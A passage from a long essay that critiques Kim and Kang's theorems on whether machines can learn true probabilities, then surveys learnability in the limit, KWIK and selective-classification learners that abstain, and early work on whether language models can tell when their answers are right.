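| Days on which 30% is wrong | The first nine | Every even day |
| Average chance of rain over 1,000 days | 30.18% | 50% |
| Share of rainy days in the long run | 30% | 50% |
| Self-assured of calibration | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration truly guaranteed | Yes | No |

Kim proves in Theorem 4.6 that if a machine learns the true probability as α, its calibration is truly guaranteed. The proof reuses the fair bets from Dawid's theorem. On a day when the forecast equals the true chance, a bet at the forecast odds is fair by the true probabilities as well as the machine's own. So over an endless series of such days, the average gain goes to zero with true probability 1, and so does the gap between *p*ₖ and α.

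The proof needs infinitely many days on which the chance is α, so Kim assumes that the probability of the conditions that produce this chance does not fade to zero. For example, Mary, who smokes, will eventually die, but as long as there are people, the probability that smoking causes lung cancer will apply to somebody. Kim also needs the conditions to occur independently, but the argument for this fails because it shows only that the chance is certain to be α *when* the conditions hold. Suppose a single coin toss at the beginning of time decides whether a town will have a sea wind every day or never. The probability of a sea wind is then 50% for every day, but in half of all cases the wind never comes. Kim could avoid the problem by assuming that the conditions recur forever.

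Kim concludes from the two worlds that being right "most of the time" must mean being right on all but a finite number of days. In the settled world, nine wrong forecasts make no difference in the long run. In the alternating world, the machine is right on infinitely many days but also wrong on infinitely many, and it rains on half the days instead of 30% of them. Its calibration fails, so by Theorem 4.6 it has not learned the probability.

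### A game against Nature

Kim turns the general argument into a game. Each day the machine chooses a forecast, and "Nature", a metaphor for whatever process produces the weather, chooses the true chance of rain. The machine wins if the two numbers are equal, and otherwise Nature wins.

Whether the machine can match the true probability depends on the order of moves. If the machine moves first and Nature can see the forecast, Nature can always choose a different probability, as in Oakes's counterexample. If Nature moves first and the machine can see the true probability, the machine can always match it. If they move at the same time, the probability of a match is strictly between 0 and 1. Kim counts the true probability as observable only if Nature moves first and the machine sees the move.

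Kim calls Nature *perverse* towards a forecast if the true chance differs from it on infinitely many of the days when the machine makes that forecast. By Theorem 4.17, the central step of the proof, if a forecast's calibration is truly guaranteed, the true probability that Nature is perverse towards it is zero. Together with Theorem 4.6, this implies that a machine can learn a chance of 30% only if its forecasts of 30% are certain to differ from the true chance at most finitely many times.

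Nature is *uniformly* perverse if every forecast has a positive probability of being wrong infinitely often, and then the machine can learn nothing. Kim argues that this happens whenever the machine must keep moving without having seen Nature's move. Nature is *selectively* perverse if at least one forecast has zero probability of being wrong infinitely often. In the settled world, 30% is the only such constant forecast. In the alternating world, there is no such constant forecast, but a machine that alternated between 30% and 70% in step with the chances would be right every day.

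When Nature spares a forecast, it makes a last change, after which the forecast stays right. Kim calls the time of this change the *stopping time*. In the settled world, that is day 10, when the chance settles at 30%.

### Sure when right and unsure when wrong

A machine can have a stopping time without having learned anything. A machine that always forecasts 30% may never have used any weather data, and in the settled world it is right from day 10 on by luck. Kim therefore also requires the machine to be self-assured, meaning that it assigns probability 1 to the stopping time arriving.

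Kim argues for the requirement on the grounds that a machine that had learned the chance could follow the proof. It could use Theorems 4.6 and 4.17 to work out that Nature is not perverse towards 30%, and so become certain of the stopping time. But both theorems assume that the machine has learned the chance. To apply them to itself, the machine must know that it has learned the chance. The argument therefore assumes something like the KK principle, which seems false for machines that learn from examples.

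Theorem 4.32 adds that a machine that learns must be self-assured of the stopping time where there is one, and must not be self-assured where there is none. Applied to the two worlds, this requirement distinguishes three machines that all forecast 30% every day.

| Sure that 30% will stay right | In the settled world | In the alternating world | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sure | Yes | Yes | No |
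| Never sure | No | No | No |
| Sure only when right | Yes | No | Yes |

This requirement is much stronger than confidence. In the settled world, the first and third machines make the same forecasts with the same certainty, and they differ only in how certain they would have been if the chances had alternated. The requirement resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition, applied to the machine's assurance instead of its forecast. It would exclude the lookup table with an extra line storing a probability of 1 that its entries are right, because that line would be the same in either world.

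A machine cannot easily meet the requirement by observing the weather. Suppose it knows that it is in one of these two worlds and at first finds them equally likely. It then records 100 even days after day 10, and it rains on 30 of them. Each dry day is 7/3 times as probable in the settled world, and each rainy day is 7/3 times as probable in the alternating one. The odds in favour of the settled world are therefore (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to one. The machine is now nearly certain, but it can reach a probability of 1 only with an infinitely long record.

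Odds like these may still be misleading if more than two worlds are possible. For any day on which a machine becomes certain, there is a world in which the chance is 30% until that day and alternates afterwards. The machine could have the same weather record there as in a world where the chance is always 30%, and it would then be just as certain, but wrong. No record of the past rules out a change in the future, which is the problem of induction. A machine can meet the requirement only if something other than its records excludes such worlds.

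Kim's proofs support a weaker requirement. The proof of Theorem 4.32 shows that a machine sure of a stopping time that never comes is wrong about its own world, and so does not learn in that world. It doesn't follow that the same machine fails to learn in the settled world. By Kim's Corollary 4.37, satisfying the Success Criterion is enough for learning, and the criterion requires only that the machine be right and assured in its actual world. In the settled world, a table that stores "30%" and a probability of 1 that this is correct satisfies the criterion. So if learning also requires that assurance be absent in the alternating world, the corollary is false. Otherwise, the table has learned the chance of rain. The first option seems better, because the table succeeds by the sort of luck the criterion was meant to exclude.

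### Counting the whole population

Kim's main result, Theorem 4.36, is that a machine learns a true probability if and only if it directly observes that probability. Kim defines direct observation as calculating how often the event occurs in a population that is available to the machine in principle, where this frequency is the true probability.

Kim and Kang illustrate this with Roald Dahl's story of the Wonka chocolate factory, which hides golden tickets in five chocolate bars. Veruca Salt's father hires data scientists to track every bar on sale in the world and every ticket already claimed. If one ticket remains among 500,000 unopened bars, a random one of those bars has a one in 500,000 chance of containing it. The data scientists do not have to estimate this chance from a sample, because they have counted all the bars.

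For weather, the population is an endless series of days. If a machine has learned that the chance of rain is 30%, its forecasts are right from some day on and its calibration is truly guaranteed, so it rains on 30% of the remaining days. Kim takes the remaining days as the population and concludes that the machine directly observes the probability. Conversely, a machine that directly observes a probability has followed a rule for collecting the population, counted, and arrived at the true probability, so it has succeeded in calculating that probability.

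The second half of this argument is true almost by definition. Kim's definition of direct observation already requires that the frequency the machine calculates be the true probability, so a machine that directly observes a probability can't have the wrong one. We can't use the theorem to work out which frequencies are true probabilities. In the alternating world, a machine can count all the days there will ever be and get 50%, which is not the chance on any of them. The machine would already have to know something about the chances to know that this is the wrong population.

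Direct observation also does not require self-assurance. A program can count every bar, divide one number by another and print the answer without assigning any probability to its own correctness. Because the program has directly observed the chance of a ticket, it has learned that chance by Theorem 4.36, but it does not satisfy the Success Criterion. Kim has to either add assurance to the definition of direct observation or stop requiring it for learning. The ticket example favours dropping the requirement, since it is hard to see what an extra line of output expressing certainty would add.

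### Calibrated but wrong every day

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Kim's proof, so this section's objections to its steps do not come from the literature. Some writers have, however, published doubts about whether true probabilities exist at all.

The most serious objection is that the forecaster in the seaside town is a counterexample to Theorem 4.17. The true chance of rain there is always either 60% or zero, so a constant forecast of 30% is wrong every day, and Nature is therefore perverse towards it. But if the wind is independent from day to day, the forecast is certain, by the true probabilities, to be calibrated. Its calibration is then truly guaranteed even though Nature is perverse towards it, a combination the theorem rules out.

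Kim's proof goes wrong where it selects the days on which the chance has one particular wrong value, such as 60%. The frequency of rain on those days is not 30%, and Kim infers that the frequency on all days can't be 30% either, but the other days may make up the difference. Elsewhere in the proof, Kim considers errors that average out, but rejects the possibility because Nature would then lose the game in the long run and so has "no reason to behave in this way". If Nature is only a metaphor for things like the wind in the seaside town, it isn't trying to win and needs no reason.

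Without Theorem 4.17, Kim can't derive from calibration that "most of the time" means all but finitely often. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% on days whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 30% on all other days. A constant forecast of 30% is wrong infinitely often, yet its calibration is truly guaranteed. It is also right nearly all the time in the ordinary sense, since it is wrong on only 1,000 of the first million days. Theorem 4.6 doesn't help either, because its proof covers only the days on which the forecast is correct, and on those days even the machine in the alternating world is calibrated.

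Kim could instead define success to require being right all but finitely often. The negative result would then follow from the definition, without calibration or a game, because a machine that may be wrong infinitely often would fail. But this would be a choice of standard rather than a discovery about learning, and Kim would have to defend it, since it isn't obvious why a machine that errs on one day in a thousand, and ever more rarely, should count as knowing nothing.

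Even if the machine in the game can't be certain of a match on any given day, it doesn't follow that its errors may continue forever, as Kim infers. Suppose the probability that Nature deviates from 30% is 1% on the first day and then shrinks fast enough for the expected number of deviations in the whole series to be finite. The deviations are then certain to stop, even though no single match is certain. A machine that forecasts 30% every day will be right on all but finitely many days without ever having seen Nature's move.

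The seaside town example also undermines Kim's argument that a machine that doubts its forecasts infinitely often cannot learn. Kim claims that such doubts contradict the machine's certainty about its own calibration. But a forecaster may know how rain in the town depends on the wind and be unable to tell the wind's direction. It will forecast 30% every day, certain both that it is calibrated and that every forecast differs from the true chance. It knows more about the town than a forecaster that has never considered the wind and is sure that 30% is exactly right.

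### Being exactly right

Kim's condition also requires forecasts to be exactly right. Suppose a machine in the settled world starts counting on day 10 and each day forecasts the share of rainy days so far. After 1,000 days, this share will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 30%, but the probability that it is exactly 30% is less than 3%. After 1,001 days it cannot be exactly 30%, because 30% of 1,001 isn't a whole number. The machine's error shrinks towards zero, but it is wrong on infinitely many days, so by Kim's standard it never learns. The machine that always forecasts 30% without ever looking at the weather does meet the truth condition. A standard of learning should not favour the second machine over the first.

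Kim and Kang defend the strict standard with theorems about what does not count as learning. In Theorem 3 they repeat Kim's result that learning implies calibration and that "most of the time" means all but finitely often. Theorem 4 shows that a machine that gets the true probability right one day and is then wrong infinitely often did not learn it even on that day, just as nobody learns the time from a broken clock that happens to be right. Theorem 5 extends this to a machine that was certain, by the true probabilities, to be right that day.

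Their example for Theorem 5 is a machine that is certain to be right for a finite number of days and then wrong every day after that. They argue that its early success must have been luck, because otherwise it could not have gone on to be wrong forever. But people often know something that later stops being true. A man may know his daughter's telephone number for ten years and keep giving people the old one after she changes it. His later mistakes do not show that he never knew it. Similarly, a weather program might know the chance of rain in a valley until a new reservoir changes the climate there. Whether its early forecasts were lucky depends on how it arrived at them.

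Kim and Kang direct Theorem 5 partly at game theorists. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger say that a player knows an event if she assigns it probability 1. Kim and Kang object that full confidence is not knowledge, and that even being right with true probability 1 is only a necessary condition for it. They make an exception for people's knowledge of their own minds, because beliefs about oneself are often guaranteed to be true. Their objection to treating confidence as knowledge is correct, and it applies equally to any machine that merely assigns an event probability 1.

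According to Theorem 6, learning a true probability is not the same as converging to it. The counterexample is a process whose true chance has one value half the time and another value the rest, like the alternating world. In that world, the frequency of rain converges to 50%, which is not the chance on any day. (The paper's argument that a machine can't sort the days without already knowing the chances fails here too, since a calendar would be enough to sort them.) The example shows that a machine should not assume its data converge to the true chance, but it doesn't show that converging to the true chance falls short of learning it, because the chances in the example never converge.

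One example that does fit the theorem is a town where the chance of rain on day *n* is 30% plus 10/*n* percentage points. A forecast of 30% is never exactly right, but by day 1,000 it is off by a hundredth of a percentage point. It seems pedantic to say that a machine with good grounds for this forecast doesn't know the chance of rain.

Kim's approach does not require the strict standard. The machine could instead believe that the true probability is within one point of α. In the settled world, the forecast of the machine that counts rainy days will, with true probability 1, eventually come within one point of 30% and stay there, so the machine will be wrong only finitely often. With this change, a machine that learns from samples can meet the truth condition without already having the exact answer.

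### Sentences and interest rates

Kim and Kang apply the theorem to two cases, and they think machines can learn the true probability only in the first, which is language. They define the *ideal corpus* as all the words and sequences of words that people have used to communicate up to a given time. It is finite, so an ideal machine could count everything in it. The probability of a word after a given sequence is the number of times the word follows that sequence, divided by the number of times the sequence occurs. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence.

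Suppose the corpus had only 1,000 words and contained "it" 20 times, "it is" 10 times and "it is raining" four times. The probability of "it is raining" would be

20/1,000 × 10/20 × 4/10 = 4/1,000.

The middle counts cancel, so the result is the number of times people have used the sentence divided by the number of words in the corpus. Kim and Kang call this the true probability and prove, in their Theorem 9, that machines can learn it. They think this is the main reason deep learning has done so well at recognizing speech.

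A machine could learn this number, but it describes what people have said, not what they are likely to say next. Any sentence that nobody has used has a probability of zero. Kim and Kang acknowledge that new sentences should not have zero probability, but reply that in speech recognition a sentence is in the corpus as soon as somebody has spoken it. However, someone must already have recognized the words in an unclear recording of "it is raining" to count it as an instance of that sentence, and recognizing them is the machine's task.

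Their other case is the neutral interest rate, or r-star, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Economists can't observe this rate directly, so they infer it from things they can measure, using a model of the economy. Since there is no population of actual values to count, Kim and Kang conclude that no machine can learn its true probability. In Theorem 10 they also claim that a machine can't tell whether an estimate is a good approximation, because it would need the truth to calculate how far the estimate is from it.

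Theorem 10 rests on a confusion between calculating an estimate's distance from the truth and putting a limit on that distance. If someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times, the share of heads has a more than 98% probability of being within five percentage points of the true chance, whatever that chance is. We can therefore know that the estimate is probably close without knowing the truth. This assumes that the tosses are independent and that the chance of heads stays the same. There is no equally simple assumption for the neutral rate, and an estimate of it may be only as good as the model behind it. Kim and Kang may be right to be pessimistic about this case, but if so, it is because economists can't check their models well enough, which could change.

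### All the true facts

The theorem also depends on there being true probabilities to learn. In *Machine Learning Without True Probabilities*, Höltgen and Williamson argue that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. They reject the usual picture of data as samples from a true distribution, especially in social settings, and propose a different mathematical framework for analysing learning. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) likewise argues that there is no distribution that produced the data, although researchers often describe recovering it as the goal of machine learning. It adds that a trained predictor is hard to separate from the particular task it was trained for. Both criticisms concern machine learning in general and do not address Kim's proof.

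Kim answers those who deny that true probabilities exist by saying that if there are none, machines cannot learn them. This keeps the negative half of the theorem true, but only trivially, because there is nothing to learn. The positive half would then apply only where we define a probability as a frequency in a finite population.

Even if there are objective probabilities, Kim's assumption about true facts may leave very few between 0 and 1. *B*ₜ contains every true fact up to today. If those facts together determine tomorrow's weather, then the true probability of rain tomorrow is 0 or 1, and a machine could learn it only by forecasting rain perfectly from some day on. Similarly, in the Wonka example, once Veruca is holding a particular bar, the true facts include whether it contains a ticket, so her true probability of winning with that bar is 0 or 1. The figure of one in 500,000 depends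 on leaving that fact out.

Kim lists three kinds of objective probability that a true probability might be: chance, relative frequency and logical probability, which is the degree to which given evidence supports a statement. These can differ, as with Kim's coin with two identical faces, where the logical probability of heads is one half but the chance is 0 or 1. The logical probability is objective, but it is not based on all the true facts.

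It would be better to say which facts a probability takes into account. The probability in "It rains on 60% of days with a sea wind" is the same for everyone, whether or not they know where the wind is coming from. Stating probabilities this way would meet Kim's demand for objectivity, and a machine with a record of the wind could learn this one.

The assumption also makes it unclear what information the machine has. Kim writes the machine's forecast as Π(*A*ₜ₊₁ | *B*ₜ), as if the machine had access to every true fact, including those nobody knows. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026), which uses similar notation, separates the true facts, which exist independently of what the machine knows, from the machine's own records, which it treats as true and uses to calculate its probability. This is more realistic, and it allows for a failure that Kim's formula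 hides. A machine may calculate perfectly from its records and still miss the true probability because the records leave out a relevant fact, such as the wind.

### From the chance of rain to the capital of Austria

Most of what people want machines to know is not a probability but a fact such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria. This is a single fact, and even an endless series of days would not give a machine infinitely many chances to get it right. The machine in Kim and Kang's language case could learn how often people have written "Vienna" after "The capital of Austria is", but that is a fact about what people have written, and they might have written it just as often if they had all been mistaken.

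One could create a series by asking the machine about many capitals and treating "its answer is correct" as the event. Kim's theorem would then apply to the chance that an answer is correct. A machine might learn that it is right about 95% of capitals without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Someone would also have to decide which questions belong in the series, as with the program that answers "not prime" to every number.

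The Success Criterion applies more widely than the theorem. Kim and Kang state it for any function a machine might learn, including the function from countries to their capitals. But there are fewer than 300 countries, so a machine that got every capital wrong would make only finitely many mistakes and still satisfy "all but finitely often". For ordinary facts, someone has to specify how many mistakes are too many and over what range of questions, because neither the criterion nor the theorem does.

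## Learners that must say when they do not know

Kim asks that a machine assign probability 1 to its forecasts staying right from some day on. Other researchers have studied learners that assign no probability to their own correctness and show how sure they are only by what they do, such as announcing a final answer, or answering some questions and replying "I don't know" to the rest.

### Right without being able to tell

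In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what it takes to learn a language from example sentences. His learner starts with a list of possible languages, one of which is the true one. It receives sentences one at a time and guesses a language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if it settles on the right guess after finitely many changes. It must succeed whichever language on the list is true and whatever the order of the sentences, as long as every sentence of the language eventually appears.

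Gierasimczuk's *Knowing One's Limits* (2010) gives an example using sets of numbers, which can stand for the floors a lift serves. The lift serves the ground floor, numbered 0, and every floor up to a top floor, which is 1, 2 or 3. A program has to find the top floor from a record of the lift's stops. It starts by guessing 1 and raises its guess only when the lift stops at a higher floor. If the record begins 0, 1, 0, 2, the guess becomes 2 at the fourth stop. If 2 is the top floor, the program is right from then on. But the lift might still stop at floor 3 later, and no record, however long, rules this out. As Gold wrote in a passage Gierasimczuk quotes, "the learner does not necessarily know when his guess is correct".

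Gold also defined a stricter standard, finite identification, in which the learner outputs nothing until it gives a single answer, which must be right. No program can do this for all three lifts. It could safely output "3" as soon as the lift stopped at floor 3. But if it output "2" after a thousand stops without a 3, it would be wrong about a lift that first went to floor 3 on its next trip.

The task would be easy if each lift served only the ground floor and one other, because the first stop above the ground would identify the lift. In general, each possibility on the list must have some finite set of observations that fits no other possibility. Stops at 0, 1 and 2 fit a lift with top floor 2, but also one with top floor 3.

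Even identification in the limit can be impossible. Suppose the list contains a lift for every possible top floor and an imaginary lift with no top floor. An opponent can send the lift up one floor at a time until the program guesses that there is no top. The opponent then keeps the lift where it is until the program names that floor as the top, and then starts sending it up again. The program either settles on a wrong guess or never settles. Belot's alternation of drought and rain defeats an open-minded learner in much the same way.

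### Stable belief and irrevocable knowledge

*Learning theory and epistemology* (Kelly, 2016) defines learning as arriving at true answers to empirical questions. Kelly and Glymour's *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* used methods like Gold's to work out when scientific inquiry can be relied on to answer a question eventually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, this kind of analysis assesses dispositions for forming beliefs.

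The emphasis on dispositions rules out one kind of luck. If 2 is the top floor, a program that always answers "2" has a true belief that never changes. But it does not identify the top floor in the limit, because it would have given the same answer about the other lifts. Gold's standard therefore excludes a lookup table that happens to be right, whereas Kim's Success Criterion accepts one if it also stores a probability of 1 that it is correct.

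Gierasimczuk translates both of Gold's standards into epistemic logic. The candidates are possible worlds, and each observation deletes the worlds that do not fit it. A program that finitely identifies the top floor reaches irrevocable knowledge, since only one world remains and no later stop can bring back a deleted one. For identification in the limit, she also ranks the worlds by plausibility, and the program believes the most plausible world that remains. If lifts with fewer floors rank higher, the program ends up with a stable true belief, which no further true information will overturn.

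The moment when the belief becomes stable resembles Kim's stopping time, except that the program need not be sure that the moment has come. If stable true belief is knowledge, the program can know the top floor without knowing that it knows. It can still be confident in its method. Gierasimczuk quotes a textbook by Sanjay Jain and colleagues, who point out that a learner can be certain that it will eventually succeed if it knows that the truth is on a list of this kind.

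Stable true belief still seems too little for knowledge. At the fourth stop, the program's belief that 2 is the top floor is true and will never change. But the belief is unsafe, because after only four stops the program could easily have been watching a lift that served floor 3 and had not gone there yet. After ten years of stops the belief would be much safer, but the model contains no probabilities and treats the two cases alike. Finite identification, by contrast, is too strict, since a program that meets this standard whenever it answers may have to watch a lift with top floor 2 for ever without answering.

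### Answering only when the candidates agree

A learner could avoid both faults by answering the questions it has settled and declining the others. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for such learners. Its first example is a program that travels repeatedly through a road network and has to find the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of road has three features, each 0 or 1, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The program can see the features but not the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0.

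After one trip along the middle route, the program has found that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these data. A program that adopts them calculates a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others. It will therefore always take the middle route, although the top route costs only 12.

A more careful program works out which costs follow from the data. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom route costs 14. The data don't determine the cost of a stretch with features (0, 0, 1), which the top route includes. The program therefore tries the top route next, observes that such a stretch costs 0, and can now calculate every cost correctly.

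In the formal definition, the learner has a set H of candidate rules, one of which is true. An environment, which may be hostile, picks one input at a time. The learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know", and it sees the output, perhaps with noise, only when it says "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed bound.

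For a finite H and noiseless observations, Li and colleagues give a simple method called the enumeration algorithm, which keeps every candidate that fits the observations so far. If all the remaining candidates give the same output for a new input, the algorithm returns that output. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", observes the true output and removes the candidates that were wrong. Suppose a program has four candidates for the lowest humidity at which fog forms, and the true one is 92%.

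| Humidity | Candidates left | Candidates that predict fog | Program's answer | Candidate struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91%, 92%, 93%, 94% | All | "Fog" | None |
| 93.5% | 91%, 92%, 93%, 94% | 91%, 92%, 93% | "I don't know" | 94% |
| 91.5% | 91%, 92%, 93% | 91% | "I don't know" | 91% |
| 92.5% | 92%, 93% | 92% | "I don't know" | 93% |
| 91.5% | 92% | None | "No fog" | None |

The program eliminates at least one candidate each time it says "I don't know", because the candidates disagreed and can't all have been right. The true candidate always survives, so the program can say "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, or three here. It would need fewer with a luckier order of evenings. If the first evening had been at 92.5%, for example, the fog would have ruled out both 93% and 94%.

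The enumeration algorithm answers when every rule it can't exclude gives the same answer. This is the logical definition of knowledge, with rules in place of states. In the earlier example, the designer did all the reasoning about what the sensor knew, but the enumeration algorithm compares the rules' answers itself and uses the result to decide whether to answer.

It can also generalize. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and a program that only memorized outcomes might need an example of each. There are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm will output "I don't know" at most 89 times.

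The framework also covers learning probabilities. To learn a coin's chance of heads to within ε, with a risk of failure of at most δ, the program says "I don't know" for (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses and then reports the share of heads. For an error of at most five percentage points and a 1% risk of failure, it needs 1,060 tosses. Kim would not count this as learning, because the reported figure will rarely be exactly right. But the method fits the premise behind Kim's self-assurance requirement, that a machine which admits errors without end has not acquired knowledge. A KWIK learner says "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and it can stop without assigning a probability to its own accuracy.

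### The price of never being wrong

A lock has 20 switches and opens for just one setting. A program sees one setting after another and has to predict whether the lock will open. If it always predicts that the lock will stay shut, it will be wrong at most once before it learns the right setting. A KWIK learner cannot do this, because any setting it has not seen might be the one that opens the lock. It may have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) uses the abstract form of this example to argue that requiring a learner to be absolutely sure is excessive.

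The objection is fair if the goal is good predictions. But the program that always outputs "shut" knows no more about the next setting than the medical program that labels every patient healthy knows about the next patient.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, added "I don't know" to Valiant's model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. They call a learner reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong answer, which is stricter than the usual philosophical sense of the word. Because a program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable but useless, as they point out, they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" for less than a fraction ε of new cases.

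Their learner uses its own ignorance to learn more. A teacher breaks up a complicated concept, such as a dependent in American tax law, into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. A later lesson might define a term using "my child or my parent", which the learner has to work out from earlier lessons. The learner keeps every formula that fits each part, because if it kept just one approximate formula, mistakes in early lessons would spoil the later ones. In later lessons it discards any example on which the formulas for an earlier part disagree, so it has correctly understood the examples it keeps.

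El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, examine how much such a program can answer. In selective classification, a program has one rule for answering and another for deciding when to answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that answering exactly when all the surviving candidates agree gives the greatest possible coverage while guaranteeing zero risk. If a program answers a question on which two surviving candidates disagree, either could be the true rule, so the answer could be wrong.

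For a finite set of candidates and *m* random examples, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

1 − (1/*m*)(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For the airfield with 1,000 possible fog thresholds, this bound guarantees 95% coverage after 13,956 evenings, with a 1% risk of a misleading sample. An ordinary PAC learner needs only 231 evenings, but it may be wrong on 5% of evenings. The first number is much larger because this bound grows with the number of candidate thresholds, rather than with the logarithm of that number as the PAC bound does.

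No formula that holds for every set of candidates could be much better, since some sets are like the lock. Thresholds are far easier to learn. Once the program has seen an evening without fog just below the true threshold and one with fog just above it, few humidities remain in dispute. A separate calculation shows that 212 evenings are enough. With infinitely many candidates, the guaranteed coverage may be zero. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, a straight line separates two kinds of points lying along two curves. However many points the program has seen, for any new point there is a line that fits all the earlier ones but misclassifies the new one.

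Caution also protects a program when circumstances change. The PAC learner that moved from the airfield to a damp valley was wrong on 40% of evenings there. On each of those evenings, the thresholds it had not ruled out gave conflicting predictions, so a selective program would have said "I don't know". The change of distribution would have lowered its coverage without making any of its answers false.

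### When the truth is not on the list

All of these models assume that the true rule is among the candidates, and zero risk depends on this assumption. Their other requirements differ.

| Model | Standard of success | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | The last guess is right | Every observation is true, and everything there is to observe turns up eventually |
| Finite identification | The only answer is right | The same |
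| KWIK | No inaccurate answers, except with probability δ, and a limited number of abstentions | The program sees the outcome after each abstention, perhaps with noise |
| Reliable learning | No wrong answers and, probably, few abstentions | Correct labels, a helpful teacher for complicated concepts and, for few abstentions, a stable distribution |
| Selective classification with zero risk | No wrong answers and as much coverage as possible | Correct labels and, for guaranteed coverage, a stable distribution |

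Suppose the program with four candidates is at an airfield where fog forms only at 95% or above. At 94.5%, all four candidates predict fog, so the program answers "fog" and is wrong. The error goes uncorrected because the program receives outcomes only after answering "I don't know". Li and colleagues note that the algorithm can detect a bad list if it runs out of candidates. This can't happen with yes-or-no questions, because the program receives an outcome only when its candidates disagree, and then some of them must be right. It can happen with three possible outcomes, for instance if some candidates predict fog, the rest predict frost, and the evening is clear.

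Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK learning limits how many times a learner may say "I don't know", even when the true rule is not among its candidates. In that case the learner must still eventually stop abstaining, although its answers need not be accurate.

A false observation can have the same effect by removing the true rule from a good list. Gierasimczuk studied this for learners that receive both positive and negative information. If there are finitely many errors and the data eventually correct each one, a learner can still succeed by moving the worlds that fit the latest observation to the top of its ranking without deleting any. A learner that deletes worlds can't recover one it has wrongly deleted, so irrevocable knowledge depends on the accuracy of the data.

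Li and colleagues left open how to adapt their framework to cases where the truth is not on the list. Later work has mostly relaxed the standard of success:

- *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) studies learners that may make a limited number of mistakes. This can help greatly. With one mistake allowed, the program in the lock example never has to say "I don't know".
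- *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) gives mistakes and abstentions each a cost. KWIK is roughly the case where a mistake costs infinitely much. The paper does not assume that a perfect rule exists, and it limits the learner's regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best available candidate.
- El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that under certain conditions a program can match the best candidate exactly on every case it answers, while the share of cases it declines shrinks as data accumulate. Finding the best candidate may take too much computation in practice.

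If fog also depends on the wind, the best humidity threshold might be wrong on 8% of evenings. A program that agrees with that threshold whenever it answers can make the same mistakes, so its assurance is no longer about the fog but only about what the threshold would predict.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, derive upper limits on a Bayesian forecaster's prediction error that hold with high probability, and use them to build a KWIK learner. These limits on present error change as data come in, so the learner can use them to decide when to stay silent. A coherent forecaster's certainty of its long-run calibration cannot serve this purpose, because it is the same every day.

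### Whose assurance it is

If an engineer lists only one candidate hypothesis, the program never says "I don't know", because the maximum number of times it can do so, |H| − 1, is zero. It answers every question without looking at any data. If the engineer happens to be right, the program meets the KWIK definition, even though its assurance comes entirely from her.

She could instead list every possible way of assigning "fog" or "no fog" to the 1,000 humidities. If each humidity always has the same outcome, the true rule must be on this list. The list depends very little on the engineer's opinion about fog, but it prevents the program from generalizing. For any humidity the program has not yet seen, half of the surviving rules predict fog and half do not, so the program can be sure only of outcomes it has already observed.

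With four candidates, the program's assurance comes partly from the engineer and partly from its data. On the first evening, at 95%, it answered "fog" before observing anything, so that answer came entirely from her list. On the last evening, at 91.5%, the list alone did not settle the answer, and the program could say "no fog" only because it had used earlier outcomes to rule out the 91% threshold. The program has established for itself only that if one of the four candidates is right, it is 92%. It relies on the engineer for the assumption that one of them is right.

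Kim and Kang object that epistemic logic requires the designer to choose the possible states, and that objection therefore applies here too. An externalist can again answer that the program knows as long as the list contains the truth. An internalist will reply that the program has a reason to believe that its answer is right if the list contains the truth, but no reason to believe that the list does contain it. Both can agree that this learner is better placed than a table that stores a probability of 1 that it is right, because whether the learner answers depends on what it has observed.

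## Whether language models can tell when they are right

Unlike a KWIK learner, a language model has no list of rules to check before it answers a question. If it has any assurance that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we have to look for it in the probabilities the model gives to words, what it writes about its own answers, or the numbers it computes while answering.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right. In one of their methods, which is still in use, the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word.

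### Several measures, several results

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also a BMW engine. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion weights, which company makes the Volvo B58. They scored six possible answers in four ways.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the words | Adjusted for length | Probability of "True" | Probe |
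|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
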